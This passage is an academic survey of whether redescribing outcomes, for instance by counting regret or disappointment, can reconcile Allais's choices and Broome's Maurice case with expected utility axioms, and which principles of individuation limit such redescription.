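Giving every outcome in a lottery the same utility looks suspicious, but other utilities work too. For the agent with the squared risk function, B was worth 0.49505, C 0.00605 and D 0.01. If 100 has a utility of 0.5 and 500 a utility of 1 in every lottery, the zero in B must have a utility of −4.995, the zero in C −0.055 and the zero in D −0.1. These figures look like a sensible theory of regret, in which by far the worst zero is the one she gets after turning down a guaranteed fortune. But we worked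 them out from her choices, and giving every outcome in a lottery the same utility fits those choices equally well.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew points out in *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) that when each outcome belongs to only one act, any utilities that average to the act's value fit the agent's preferences. If the probabilities are the agent's own and not stated in advance, any probabilities fit as well. An observer then can't learn anything about the utilities of one act's outcomes from her choice between two other acts. Buchak calls this problem belief and desire proliferation, because one can credit the agent with almost any beliefs and desires.

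The proof concerns redescription without limits. It doesn't show that "0 with regret" is a bogus outcome for someone who would feel regret, and most philosophers who defend redescription want some rule about which differences count. Baccelli and Mongin think these rules don't address the main faults of redescription, which would remain even if everyone agreed that regret can make two outcomes different.

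### What the relabelling leaves out

One of those faults is that relabelling saves the axiom only by making it no longer apply. She prefers A to B, and the relabelled axiom allows her to choose either C or D. Baccelli and Mongin want a redescription under which the axiom and her preference for A together imply that she prefers D. They compare the relabelling to dismissing a failed experiment because the conditions were not right for the test. The conditions may indeed have been wrong, but pointing this out doesn't explain the result.

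This seems a lot to expect of a consistency axiom, which we cannot use to work out how much anyone regrets anything. The expected utility formula implies both choices if "0 with regret" has a utility below −0.65. But the explanation then depends on that utility, and we would need evidence for it besides the choices it is supposed to explain.

The relabelling is also incomplete. If regret matters, it matters wherever the other option would have paid more. Someone who takes A or C and sees ball 7 has missed 500. Disappointment, which compares an outcome with what the same lottery might have given, arises in still more cases. B can disappoint in two ways, by paying 100 or nothing instead of 500. C and D can each disappoint in one way, and A can't disappoint at all. Once every outcome is labelled, the verdict depends on how all these feelings balance, so an explanation based on a single zero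 can't settle it.

Baccelli and Mongin's remaining complaint is that people who relabel outcomes rarely look at the theories of regret and disappointment that economists have been developing since the early 1980s. They therefore apply some of these theories to Allais's lotteries.

### Regret, ball by ball

Savage discussed the minimax regret rule in 1951. An option's regret for a given ball is the highest utility available on that ball minus the utility the option gives. The agent chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. The rule does not use probabilities, which suits Allais's very prudent person.

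| Option | Regret on balls 1–10 | Regret on ball 11 | Regret on balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rather than B | u(500) − u(100) | 0 | 0 |
| B rather than A | 0 | u(100) − u(0) | 0 |
| C rather than D | u(500) − u(100) | 0 | 0 |
| D rather than C | 0 | u(100) − u(0) | 0 |

If the utilities are 0, 0.8 and 1, the largest regret is 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, so she chooses A. The largest regrets for C and D are also 0.2 and 0.8, so she chooses C. The two choices would match for any other utilities too, because the two halves of the table are identical. Minimax regret satisfies the sure-thing principle and so cannot produce Allais's pattern. The same is true of rules that average the regrets instead of taking the largest, provided that they compare the options ball by ball.

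The person's original explanation was therefore wrong about ball 11. She said she would shrug if D paid nothing, because she was probably going to win nothing anyway. But if ball 11 is drawn, she has given up 100 by choosing D over C, just as she would have by choosing B over A.

Her explanation makes better sense if the two options are settled by separate draws. With separate draws, when D pays nothing, C would also have paid nothing 89 times out of 100, while A would always have paid. The regret theory that Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published in 1982 assumes separate draws, and Baccelli and Mongin acknowledge that it can produce Allais's pattern, though it violates the sure-thing principle. Allais's lotteries, as stated, don't specify how the draws are related. The table of balls does, and whether regret can explain his choices depends on that relation.

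### Disappointment and the average

Including disappointment in the description of an outcome works better. In a simplified version of a rule from David Bell (1985), the value of winning x is u(x) − d(s), where s is the amount by which x falls short of the lottery's average payout and d increases with s. The averages are 100 for A, 139 for B, 11 for C and 50 for D. Winning nothing is then worth u(0) − d(139) in B and u(0) − d(50) in D, so the two zeros differ only in the degree of disappointment.

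Baccelli and Mongin compare the options by their worst cases and conclude that the agent chooses A and D. But C has a better worst case than D, because falling short of an average of 11 is less disappointing than falling short of 50. Allais's pattern can still appear if the agent takes expectations instead. Suppose the utilities of 0, 100 and 500 are 0, 10 and 14, and d is 0.07 times the square root of the shortfall. Then A is worth 10 and B 9.90, while C is worth 0.89 and D 0.95. Without disappointment B would be worth 10.3, so she chooses A because of disappointment.

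Very little of that effect comes from the zero. Disappointment takes 0.397 off the value of B, and 0.389 of this comes from winning 100 when the average was 139. Winning nothing accounts for 0.008, since it is so unlikely. Even if disappointment grew with the square of the shortfall, the 100 would count for seven times as much as the zero. So the usual relabelling, which marks only the zero, leaves out most of what makes this model work, and the charge of incompleteness is a good one. (It may also be a reason to doubt the model. Few people would sulk over 100 million because the average was 139.)

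The rule violates the sure-thing principle for sums of money. If balls 12–100 pay 0 instead of 100, B becomes D and its average payoff drops from 139 to 50, which changes how bad it is to win nothing on ball 11. The preference therefore depends on balls where the two options pay the same. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that a worked-out theory of such feelings can keep the principle or produce Allais's choices, but not both.

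A defender of redescription need not accept this. Bell's rule takes an expectation over outcomes such as "0 when the average was 139", and when we describe outcomes that way, the agent violates none of the axioms. The substitution axiom still applies to lotteries that have the same average, because their mixtures have that average too and every label stays the same. The agent obeys the axiom for those lotteries. It fails to connect Allais's two choices only because his four lotteries have four different averages. Bell's rule also constrains the agent's choices, since it must use the same u and d for every lottery.

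Mongin and Baccelli answer that feelings belong in the evaluation of outcomes, not in their definition, and that it would be "utterly unpractical" to build a theory of regret or disappointment by including feelings in the outcomes. They may be right that their formula is more practical, but the agent may still be maximising an expectation.

The redescription that comes closest to passing their test concerns a different problem, which Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn holds one red ball and two others, each of which is either black or yellow. Ellsberg thought it reasonable to bet on red rather than black, but on "black or yellow" rather than "red or yellow". The two pairs of bets differ only in what they pay on yellow, so these choices violate the sure-thing principle. Several theories treat the uncertainty about the urn's contents separately from the uncertainty about which ball comes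 out. The agent can, for instance, calculate her expected utility for each possible urn, take its square root, and then average the results over the urns. Suppose that winning has a utility of 1 and losing 0, and that the other two balls are equally likely to be black–black, black–yellow, yellow–black or yellow–yellow. Red then scores 0.577 and black 0.493, while "black or yellow" scores 0.816 and "red or yellow" 0.803. The sure-thing principle holds at each stage but fails for the gamble as a whole. Baccelli and Mongin count this as a fair success, but the theory leaves the outcomes as plain sums of money. It redescribes the states instead, and changes the rule for combining them.

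### Are bygones bygones?

Mongin and Baccelli also argue against the relabelling by splitting the gamble into stages. B is a 0.11 chance of L⁺ with a 0.89 chance of 100, and D is a 0.11 chance of L with a 0.89 chance of 0. Suppose that in each case the 0.11 chance comes up and the person then wins nothing in the second draw. She has just missed 500. They argue that what the other 0.89 would have paid no longer matters, so she has no more reason to feel bad after B than after D, and no reason to distinguish L⁺ from L. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theory treats the staged gamble and the single draw as one lottery, so there is no reason to make the distinction in the single draw either. A defender could reject that part of the theory, but the relabelling was meant to protect the theory.

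If one first draw decides the stage for both options, this argument is sound for regret even without the remark about bygones. A and C would each have paid 100 at the second stage, so the person has given up the same amount either way.

Her disappointment depends on when she starts counting. If she counts from the second draw, she has fallen short of L's average, about 455, in both cases. If she counts from the moment she chose, she has fallen short of 139 in one case and 50 in the other. Mongin and Baccelli take for granted that she counts from the second draw. But someone who cares about all the risk she has run counts from the moment she chose. Her disappointment depends only on the overall probabilities, so she can treat the staged gamble and the single draw alike. The argument begs the question against her, because it assumes that past risks no longer matter, which she denies.

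Many people may not care about past risks as she does. Far fewer people chose A and D when Conlisk described the lotteries in three steps, as one would expect if many of them stop thinking about a chance once it has passed. But this result doesn't show that caring about past risks is irrational.

### Buchak's rule as an expectation

Pettigrew tries to redescribe outcomes without making the theory trivial. He thinks the value of an act should be an expectation, but he wants to allow the preferences that Buchak allows. Her rule gives each outcome the weight r(the chance of doing at least that well) − r(the chance of doing better). Pettigrew divides this weight by the outcome's probability and multiplies the outcome's utility by the result. The product is the utility of getting that outcome from that act, and the ordinary expectation of these new utilities equals the value that Buchak's rule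 assigns to the act.

This avoids proliferation because the new utilities are determined by the agent's risk function and what each outcome is worth to her when she is certain to get it. They are therefore as unique as the old utilities they come from.

In *Risk and Rationality* Buchak had argued that no such scheme could work, because either the number of outcomes grows without limit and their utilities are unconstrained, or the constraints on the utilities are too strong for any consistent assignment. Ties in utility were the obstacle. Suppose two outcomes have the same utility and probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, with a 0.4 chance of something better and a 0.3 chance of something worse. With the squared risk function, their multipliers are 1.2 and 0.9 if we list the likelier one first, but 1.0 and 1.3 if we list it second. Pettigrew lumps tied outcomes together, which gives both a multiplier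 of 1.1. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak concedes that this answers her objection.

She then raises another problem. Utility functions that differ only by a constant represent the same preferences, but Pettigrew's multipliers turn them into new utilities that rank the outcomes differently. Allais's lottery B is an example of this for the squared risk function.

| Outcome of B | Multiplier | New utility if the old ones are 0, 0.5, 1 | New utility if the old ones are −1, −0.5, 0 |
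|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.99 | 0 | −1.99 |
| 100 | 1.09 | 0.545 | −0.545 |
| 500 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

Winning 100 from B is better than winning 500 from B on the first scale, but worse on the second. The scales also differ in which outcomes depend on their context. Winning nothing has the same utility in B as in D on the first scale, but on the second its utility is −1.99 in B and −1.1 in D. Buchak argues that if there is any fact about how the agent ranks these outcomes, the new utilities can't track it. Even on the view that utilities only summarise preferences, the new ones correspond to no recognisable feature of those preferences. By contrast, an observer can tell apart the utilities, probabilities and risk function in her own theory.

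The objection is strong against multiplying utilities, but one can instead add to each outcome's utility the lottery's value under Buchak's rule minus its ordinary expected utility. B has an ordinary expected utility of 0.545 and a value of 0.49505, so each outcome of B loses 0.04995. The new expected utility then equals the value under Buchak's rule, more money is still better than less, and adding a constant to the whole utility scale doesn't change the ranking of lotteries. This amounts to counting the risk of a lottery as part of each outcome, which is close to a proposal that Paul Weirich made in 1986. But any rule that values sure outcomes at their utilities can be turned into an expectation this way, so requiring an expectation rules out none of these rules. Any restriction on preferences comes from the risk function, and the recast theory permits exactly the same preferences as Buchak's.

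Another reason Buchak resists is that she takes decision theory to describe how people choose means to their ends, where acts are the means and outcomes are the ends. Attaching utility to "500 from D" mixes the two. Pettigrew replies that people reasonably care how an outcome comes about. Following Bernard Williams, he notes that a person may think a prisoner's death worse at her own hands than at the hands of a firing squad. She starts from the badness of the death when someone else causes it and adjusts for her own part. Pettigrew suggests that the Allais chooser similarly starts from the value of 500 for certain and adjusts for the risk.

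The example shows that an act can be part of what someone cares about, but not that everyone who chooses A and D cares about this. A person might value 500 million the same however she won it, and still play safe when she can.

### Two things called utility

Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, thinks the disagreement is largely verbal. Economists want to derive laws of supply and demand from regularities in what people buy, so they define utility over goods or money, regardless of how a person came by them. Philosophers mostly want a general account of how to pursue one's goals given what one knows, so their utility function covers everything the agent ultimately cares about, including politeness, safety and regret. With utility defined this broadly, any behaviour can maximise expected utility, because an agent's only goal could be to behave that way.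 Schwarz thinks this is correct, since the theory was never meant to say which goals to have.

He therefore rejects any substantive limit on redescription, even one that bars only distinctions no rational person would care about. Suppose someone irrationally prefers x to y and pays to get x. Her desire may be foolish, but she acts as she should given that desire, and a theory that counts x and y as one outcome can't describe her properly. He also doesn't accept that redescription is unsystematic, since one can always take outcomes to be whole worlds. Schwarz adds that if he wanted to predict consumer behaviour, he would try keeping the expected utility formula and constraining the utility function, as Pettigrew does.

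This explains much of the misunderstanding. It also gives Allais most of what he wanted, because on the philosophers' usage expected utility theory allows a rational person to choose A and D. But one substantive disagreement remains. Imagine someone who wants only money. She would feel no regret, and she doesn't mind having run a risk once it is over. She chooses A and D because she gives extra weight to the worst that could happen. On the philosophers' theory, her choices are a mistake, since no utility function on money fits them. Buchak thinks she is rational. We can't use choices between the lotteries to distinguish her from someone who would hate to win nothing after refusing a guarantee, because both of them choose A and D.

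## Which differences of context or understanding may separate two outcomes?

Treating the zero in B and the zero in D as two outcomes is accurate for someone who would hate to win nothing after refusing a guarantee. For someone who wants only money, it hides a violation of the substitution axiom. To tell these cases apart, we need a principle of individuation, a rule for when two outcomes may count as different. The philosopher John Broome argued in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that decision theory needs such a principle. He made his case with transitivity, which far fewer people dispute than the substitution axiom.

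### Maurice's holiday

In Broome's example, Maurice chooses between pairs of activities. He picks staying at home over visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him, Rome over mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and mountaineering over staying at home because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay. These preferences form a cycle, so no utility function on the three options can represent them.

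Maurice can answer that staying at home is two different outcomes, because it is restful if he has turned down Rome and shameful if he has turned down mountaineering. His three choices fit a transitive ranking if he puts home-instead-of-Rome first, then Rome, then mountaineering, then home-instead-of-mountaineering.

Unfortunately, this answer is open to everybody. If the description of each option includes what the agent turned down, the outcomes in one pairwise choice never turn up in another. We can give whatever she takes a utility of 1 and whatever she leaves a utility of 0, and any set of strict pairwise preferences becomes transitive. Unlimited redescription made the expected utility formula empty in much the same way. (Transitivity would still govern pairs such as home-instead-of-Rome and mountaineering, but no choice could ever present Maurice with that pair.)

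Broome argues against a view he calls moderate Humeanism, after David Hume's claim that reason doesn't tell us what to want. A moderate Humean holds that no preference is irrational by itself, but that several preferences can be irrational together if they are inconsistent. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, sets out Broome's argument in seven steps, roughly as follows. Rational preferences are transitive. Maurice seems rational, and his preferences become transitive when the outcomes are redescribed. But if every redescription is acceptable, transitivity rules nothing out, so there must be a limit. Either we may not count certain outcomes as different, or we may, but a rational person must be indifferent between them. Either limit makes particular preferences irrational whatever else the agent prefers, which a moderate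 Humean can't accept. She must therefore allow every pattern of choice or stop being a Humean.

### Three principles and one Allais agent

Buchak collects three principles of individuation. In her handbook chapter *Decision Theory* she notes that it usually makes no difference whether a principle merges two outcomes or requires indifference between them, since the same choices are permitted either way. The principles are these:

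- Broome: two outcomes are different if and only if it is rational to prefer one to the other because of some way in which they differ.
- James Dreier: they are different if and only if the agent does prefer one to the other.
- Philip Pettit: they are different if and only if they differ in properties that the agent wants or wants to avoid.

Broome holds that a difference between outcomes makes it rational to prefer one to the other if it affects how good they are. The person who says she would never forgive herself for winning nothing in B expects to feel regret, which is unpleasant and so plausibly makes that outcome worse. Under Broome's principle, she can therefore treat the two zeros as different outcomes and choose A and D without violating the axiom.

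It is harder to say which feelings don't count. Filipović's *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (2024) changes Maurice's story so that he would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after turning down real ones. Whether feeling silly separates two outcomes depends on whether it makes staying at home worse, and Filipović argues that we can't decide this without already knowing whether Maurice may reasonably tell the outcomes apart. We could avoid this circularity by counting every unpleasant feeling, but then the principle would exclude very little. If only some feelings count, Broome needs a list of them. José Luis Bermúdez has a related worry about basing the theory on goodness. According to a review of his 2009 book *Decision Theory and Rationality*, he thinks such a theory can't guide action because people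 can't use the relation of being objectively better in their practical reasoning.

Baccelli and Mongin find Broome's word "rational" ambiguous. It might mean that a preference is justified, or only that it fits the agent's other attitudes. On the weaker reading, a theorist can suppose that the person who wants only money dislikes losing after refusing a guarantee, and conclude that her choices are consistent. Dreier objected that someone may not have the preference that could rationalise her choices. If the person has no such dislike, her choices are inconsistent.

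Dreier's own principle avoids this mistake. The regretful person ranks the zero in D above the zero in B, so for her they are different outcomes. The person who wants only money is indifferent between the two zeros, so for her they are the same outcome, and she violates the axiom by choosing A and D. The principle therefore distinguishes two people who make the same choices between the four lotteries.

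However, the principle doesn't justify choosing A for everyone who feels some regret. If 0, 100 and 500 have utilities of 0, 0.85 and 1, A is better than B only when "0 with regret" has a utility below −0.65. A person whose regret only lowers it to −0.1 can still treat the two zeros as different outcomes, but she should choose B, because B is worth 0.8555 and A is worth 0.85.

Baccelli and Mongin think it is fruitless to try to find out what she prefers by asking whether she distinguishes the two zeros on ball 11, because the relabelled table is a theorist's construction that she may not understand. If she answers that she would have regretted choosing B, this doesn't show that she and the theorist describe the outcomes in the same way. But we can ask her in ordinary words whether winning nothing would bother her more in one case than in the other. Someone who wants only money would say no.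 Deriving a number like −0.65 from such an answer is much harder.

Pettit's principle gives the same verdicts on these two people. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that it is independent of Dreier's, since the properties someone cares about are her reasons for her preferences. But the two principles can disagree. Suppose someone would regret losing in B but would also feel proud of having dared to refuse a fortune, and the two feelings cancel out. The zeros in B and D are then different outcomes on Pettit's principle and the same outcome on Dreier's, though this can't affect her choices, because both zeros have the same utility. The disagreement does matter if she prefers the zero in D even though nothing she cares about distinguishes it from the zero in B. Dreier's principle then lets her treat them as different outcomes, and Pettit's does not. So Pettit requires a preference to be based on some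 property the agent cares about, but doesn't restrict which properties she may care about.

Baccelli and Mongin would choose Dreier's principle over Broome's if they had to. Where evidence about the agent is missing, they would use Broome's to make a charitable guess, for example that Sen's guest took the smaller slice of cake out of politeness.

### Is consistency enough?

Dreier hoped to rescue the moderate Humean by asking Maurice whether he cares that he stayed at home instead of going mountaineering. If Maurice does care, his preferences are fine. If he merely hadn't noticed that they were circular, they are irrational. Transitivity would then rule out some preferences without dictating what Maurice should want.

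Mamou objects with the case of Mauricette, who makes the same choices for other reasons. She prefers the mountains to home because she loves skiing, and she likes Rome even more than the mountains. But going to Rome makes her homesick if she could have stayed at home. If we tested only her attitude to staying at home, we would wrongly judge her preferences irrational, because the option that changes with the alternative is Rome. Dreier could test every option, but Mamou thinks it implausible that people must make so many imaginary comparisons before settling on a description. This objection seems too quick, since Mauricette only has to examine the three options and can explain straight away which one changes.

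Mamou's own reply to Broome is that decision theory starts from a description that includes everything the agent cares about. Maurice can claim this for either the three-outcome description or the four-outcome one, but not for both. His preferences are intransitive and irrational if the three-outcome description is complete, but not if the four-outcome one is. Which description is complete is a question for a separate theory of representation. Moderate Humeanism takes no position on that theory, so Broome is wrong to say that a Humean must reject every limit on redescription. Mamou concedes that an opponent of Hume might still win the argument within that theory.

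Filipović thinks this only moves the problem. His counterexample is Herb, who invests purely for the return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault and Renault to Volkswagen, but Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is the alternative. Since the alternative matters to Herb, a complete description of each outcome would include it, and his preferences would no longer be circular. Filipović adds that Herb can pass Dreier's test too, if we give him suitable preferences between the more finely described outcomes.

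The example is less damaging than it looks. If Herb wants only a return, he doesn't care which shares he turned down, and both Dreier and Mamou can call him irrational. If he hates holding Fiat when he could have had Volkswagen, he wants something besides a return, however strange, and his choices get it for him. In another version, Herb expects Italian shares to do worse than German ones because of the two countries' history in the Second World War. His beliefs are at fault there, and even Hume allowed that a false belief can make a preference unreasonable.

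Filipović also raises a general dilemma. If the agent's own interests determine what counts as a distinct outcome, the same interests both divide up the outcomes and rank them, and the two are unlikely to conflict. If something else determines it, we need a theory of legitimate concerns, which will vary from place to place, as ideas of cowardice do. He proposes keeping outcomes coarse, so that a person could choose or trade them whatever else was on offer, and giving up transitivity as a universal requirement. Maurice could then take the first acceptable option he finds, which in some settings works better than looking for the best one. On this approach, the Allais agent's zeros count as the same outcome, and it remains open whether she ought to obey the axiom in her situation.

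Schwarz (2017), in *Localism in decision theory*, would reject the coarse outcomes because people reasonably care about risk, fairness and integrity, and no list of tradeable goods contains these. He argues that even without limits on outcomes, the theory still restricts an agent's preferences, and the agent's desires can still conflict. There is nothing wrong with a poker player taking wild risks for the thrill, but if he also wants to be someone who makes money in the long run, his taste for risk conflicts with that desire. Schwarz has some sympathy for the idea that some desires are irrational, but he would start with odder ones, such as wanting a number of dollars divisible by 217.

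Broome is therefore right that choices alone can't show that anyone's preferences are intransitive if an outcome may include the alternatives to it. This is a serious problem for a Humean who identifies preference with choice. It is less serious for one who thinks of preferences as judgements, because whether Maurice minds being a coward is a fact about him, which a theorist isn't free to stipulate.

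### A fact or an understanding of it

Maurice turns down the mountains whether he goes to Rome or stays at home instead, but he regards going to Rome as cultured and staying at home as cowardly. It is a fact about the situation that he turned down the mountains, while the cowardice is part of how he understands it, and somebody else might call staying at home sensible.

Sen's guest changed her mind about tea because the offer of cocaine was evidence about her host, but a person's understanding can change even if she learns nothing that bears on the decision.

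In *Understanding Action* (1991), Frederic Schick argues that what people do depends on how they understand their options, as well as on what they believe and want. One of his examples comes from George Orwell's account of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell had gone out to shoot fascists when an enemy soldier ran along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't fire, because he now saw the man as a fellow creature. He learned nothing relevant from seeing the trousers, as he already knew that fascists were human beings. He still believed that the man was an enemy, and he still wanted to win the war. On Schick's theory, his understanding of the shot changed from shooting a fascist to shooting a fellow creature. Both descriptions were true throughout, so his beliefs and desires explain what he did only if we add which description he had in mind.

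Suppose that, for Orwell, shooting a fascist has a utility of 1, holding fire 0, and shooting a fellow creature −1. His choice can change without any change in these numbers if he comes to see the man he is aiming at as a fellow creature rather than a fascist. But the event in which the bullet hits the man has no single utility.

In *Frame It Again* (2020), Bermúdez defends people who keep both descriptions of an act in mind. His example is Agamemnon, who must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia before the goddess Artemis will let the Greek fleet sail. Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, and he prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. He also knows that following Artemis's will means murdering his daughter. Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical and thinks they can be rational, because each frame, or way of describing the act, brings out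 reasons that the other hides. Agamemnon would understand his situation less well if he saw the act only as obedience or only as murder.

### Should the description matter?

Most decision theorists accept the opposite principle, that different descriptions of the same options should not lead to different preferences. Tversky and Kahneman called this invariance. Their best-known case, from 1981, concerns a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72 per cent chose the certain option. A second group chose between letting 400 people die for certain and a one-third chance that nobody would die, and 78 per cent chose the gamble. Both groups faced the same numbers of deaths with the same probabilities.

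Mamou points out that the charge of inconsistency assumes that being saved and not dying are the same to the person choosing. For most people they surely are. If someone agrees that 200 saved out of 600 means 400 dead, and can't name anything she cares about that is present under only one description, Pettit's principle gives her no reason to separate the outcomes, and it is hard to see why Broome's would. Dreier's more permissive principle requires counting them as two outcomes if she still prefers "200 saved" to "400 dead" after thinking it over.

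Invariance is harder to assess when each description mentions something that matters. Mamou illustrates Pettit's view with John, who wants to go to the cinema, although his mother wants to spend the evening with him and would be disappointed. "Seeing the film" and "disappointing his mother" are both true of his going. Suppose that the film is worth 5 to him, disappointing his mother −3, and staying in 1. He goes if he thinks only of the film and stays in if he thinks only of his mother, but each description leaves out something he cares about. If the values add up, going is worth 2 when he counts both, which is more than staying in, so he should go however the options are worded. Pettit therefore thinks that John's preferences depend on the properties of going out, not on how he describes it. A single utility function is enough for John, provided that his description of going out is complete.

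Defenders of invariance can treat Agamemnon in the same way. He can obey the goddess and kill his daughter so that the fleet can sail, or he can spare her, which leaves the fleet stranded and the goddess angry. They can say that once he considers all these consequences together, he should have a single ranking of the two options. Bermúdez can reply that there may be no neutral way of weighing obedience against murder, because how heavily each counts depends on the frame. If that is true, a fuller description won't help, since Agamemnon already knows all the facts. But this looks like a reason to doubt that his preferences are complete. It doesn't show that he has two complete rankings, and he has only one decision to make.

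### Outcomes in the agent's own words

In *Constructive Decision Theory* (2021), Lawrence Blume, David Easley and Joseph Halpern start with instructions in the agent's own language, such as "if ball 11 comes up, take nothing; otherwise take 100". These combine tests ("ball 11 comes up") with simple choices ("take nothing"). Other theorists start with a list of states and outcomes, so they have to decide how finely to describe them before they can apply any axiom. Blume, Easley and Halpern construct the states and outcomes later. If the agent's preferences between instructions satisfy certain axioms, they can construct a set of states, a set of outcomes, a probability function and a utility function with which she maximises expected utility.

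The main axiom, cancellation, applies to two equally long lists of instructions that, in every state, contain the same simple choices, perhaps in a different order. The agent must not weakly prefer every item on one list to its counterpart on the other and strictly prefer at least one.

This axiom rules out Allais's pattern if the simple choices are plain sums of money. Suppose one list contains A and D, and the other contains B and C. On balls 1–10, each list gives one 100 and one 500. On every other ball, each gives one 100 and one 0. Because the lists match, she can't prefer both A to B and D to C without violating the axiom. But if her language has a separate expression for taking nothing after refusing a guaranteed 100, and she uses it for B's outcome on ball 11, the lists no longer match on that ball and the axiom doesn't apply. The theory has no way to tell outcomes apart beyond her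 own vocabulary.

The same approach can explain some framing effects. If the agent doesn't realise that "200 people survive" and "400 people die" are equivalent, the constructed states can include one where 200 survive but 400 do not die. She then maximises expected utility over a set of states, some of which are impossible. Agamemnon knows that "follow Artemis's will" and "murder my daughter" describe the same act, so this explanation doesn't apply to him. However, his language can include them as two simple choices, and cancellation doesn't require him to value them equally.

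This flexibility makes the numbers less informative. If the constructed outcomes depend on the state, probability and utility are hard to separate. For example, if a prize on heads adds 0.2 to the value of a bet, heads might have a probability of 0.5 and the prize a utility of 0.4, or heads might have a probability of 0.25 and the prize a utility of 0.8.

### One function or several?

The positions differ in what they attach utilities to, and so in how many utility functions they give to one person.

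| Position | What has a utility | Utility functions for one person |
|---|---|---|
| Broome | Outcomes that it is rational to rank differently | One, or none if her preferences over them violate an axiom |
| Dreier | Outcomes that she does rank differently | One, or none, as with someone who simply hadn't noticed a circle |
| Pettit | Outcomes that differ in properties she cares about | One, or none if her preferences over them violate an axiom |
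| Filipović | Things she could choose or trade whatever else is on offer | One where the axioms hold; none for Maurice |
| Invariance | The facts, however anyone words them | One, or none if her preferences vary with the wording |
| Schick | Facts as she understands them | One, but the same fact can have several utilities |
| Bermúdez | Outcomes within a frame | One for each frame |
| Blume, Easley and Halpern | Outcomes constructed from her language | One, but many others may fit her preferences equally well |

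The last row and Buchak's worry about the proliferation of beliefs and desires both concern what an observer can know, so neither implies that the agent has many utility functions. Buchak does describe a case that comes closer. If some of a person's preferences are nearly consistent with one set of beliefs and desires and the rest with another, and the two groups divide along some natural line, we might say that she is "of two minds". An Agamemnon who wanted to sail whenever he thought of the goddess, and to go home whenever he thought of his daughter, would fit that description.

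Whether such a person has two utility functions or one is partly a matter of notation. We can write the value of killing Iphigenia as an entry in each of two functions, or as two entries in one function whose outcomes include the frame. However, we can rescale two separate functions independently, so we can't use them to determine whether Agamemnon dreads the murder more than he values obedience. A single function would allow that comparison, but the von Neumann–Morgenstern method of finding it uses gambles. He would have to compare failing his people for certain with a half chance of following Artemis's will and a half chance of murdering his daughter. Iphigenia dies either way, so this is a gamble only if a coin could decide how he will see the act.

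## Does the theorem still apply when outcomes include what might have happened?

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes that the agent has preferences over every lottery on the set of outcomes. If the outcomes are sums of money, someone could in principle offer her any of these lotteries. But if they include what else was on offer or what might have happened, many of the lotteries can't exist. This problem affects most outcomes that depend on context. In a more exotic case, no coin toss could decide whether Agamemnon will see the killing of his daughter as obedience or as murder.

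### Lotteries that nobody could offer

The theorem requires the person who would hate "0 with regret" to have a preference between D, which gives a 0.10 chance of 500 and otherwise 0, and a lottery that replaces the 0 with "0 with regret". But when she chooses between C and D, she can't regret turning down a sure gain, because nobody has offered her one.

The usual way to measure u(100) is to find the chance of 500 that is as good to her as 100 for sure. This fails too, because taking that gamble means turning down a sure 100, so losing always gives her "0 with regret" instead of plain 0.

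Some of the lotteries the theorem requires are contradictory. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, discuss a problem that the economist Peter Diamond raised in 1967. A hospital has one kidney for two patients, Ann and Bob, who have equal claims to it. Many people would rather hold a fair draw than simply give the kidney to either patient. No utility function on "Ann gets it" and "Bob gets it" fits this preference, because the draw's expected utility is the average of the two utilities, which can't be larger than both. A utility function can fit if "Ann gets it after a fair draw" is a separate outcome. But the theorem then also requires a lottery that gives this outcome with probability 1, which is contradictory because a draw that Ann is certain to win isn't fair.

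Savage's theory has the same difficulty. He assumes that the agent has preferences over all possible acts, including constant acts, which give the same outcome in every state. He needs constant acts to define preferences between outcomes: x is better than y if getting x in every state is better than getting y in every state. So the agent must have preferences about an act that gets her caught in the rain even in the state where it stays dry. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that Savage's outcomes must also include everything that matters to the agent, since otherwise their utility could vary with the state. Both requirements are hard to meet because the more of its circumstances an outcome includes, the fewer states it can occur in.

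Even ordinary outcomes can lead to impossible gambles. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives the example of a gamble that brings fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. A coin can't determine the weather, so the agent has to imagine that someone has offered her this gamble. In *Weighing Goods*, Broome defends preferences that nobody could act on. If a preference is a judgement about which outcome is better, Maurice can think it worse to stay at home after turning down the mountains than after turning down Rome, although he will never choose between the two.

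This is a good defence of Maurice's preference and of the gamble on the weather, but it doesn't help with the kidney case, where there is no coherent situation to judge. Besides a ranking of outcomes, the theorem requires the exact probability at which the agent is indifferent between one outcome and a gamble on two others. Few people could find that probability by imagining a gamble that nobody could offer. An economist who identifies preference with choice can't use the defence.

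### What Allais's choices leave open

Without the impossible comparisons, the agent's choices constrain her utilities much less. Let u(0) = 0, u(500) = 1, u(100) = x and u(0 with regret) = −r. She prefers A to B if x > 0.10 + 0.89x − 0.01r, which simplifies to r > 10 − 11x. As before, she prefers D to C if x < 10/11. Allais's two choices imply only these two inequalities.

So x could be 0.9 with r just above 0.1, or x could be 0.5 with r just above 4.5. These utility functions agree about 0 and 500 but not about 100, so neither is a positive affine transformation of the other. The first describes someone who is cautious about money and hardly minds regret, and the second describes someone who is less cautious about money and dreads regret. We could tell them apart with an impossible comparison, by asking what chance of 500, with "0 with regret" otherwise, is as good as a plain 0 for certain.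 The first person would answer about 9 per cent, and the second about 82 per cent.

Other choices that she could really face would also help. Suppose she can choose between a 0.20 chance of 100 and a 0.15 chance of 500. She has no sure gain to refuse, so both zeros are plain. She takes the chance of 100 if x is 0.9 and the chance of 500 if x is 0.5. More choices like this would determine x. We could then work out r from the smallest chance of 500 that she would accept instead of 100 for sure.

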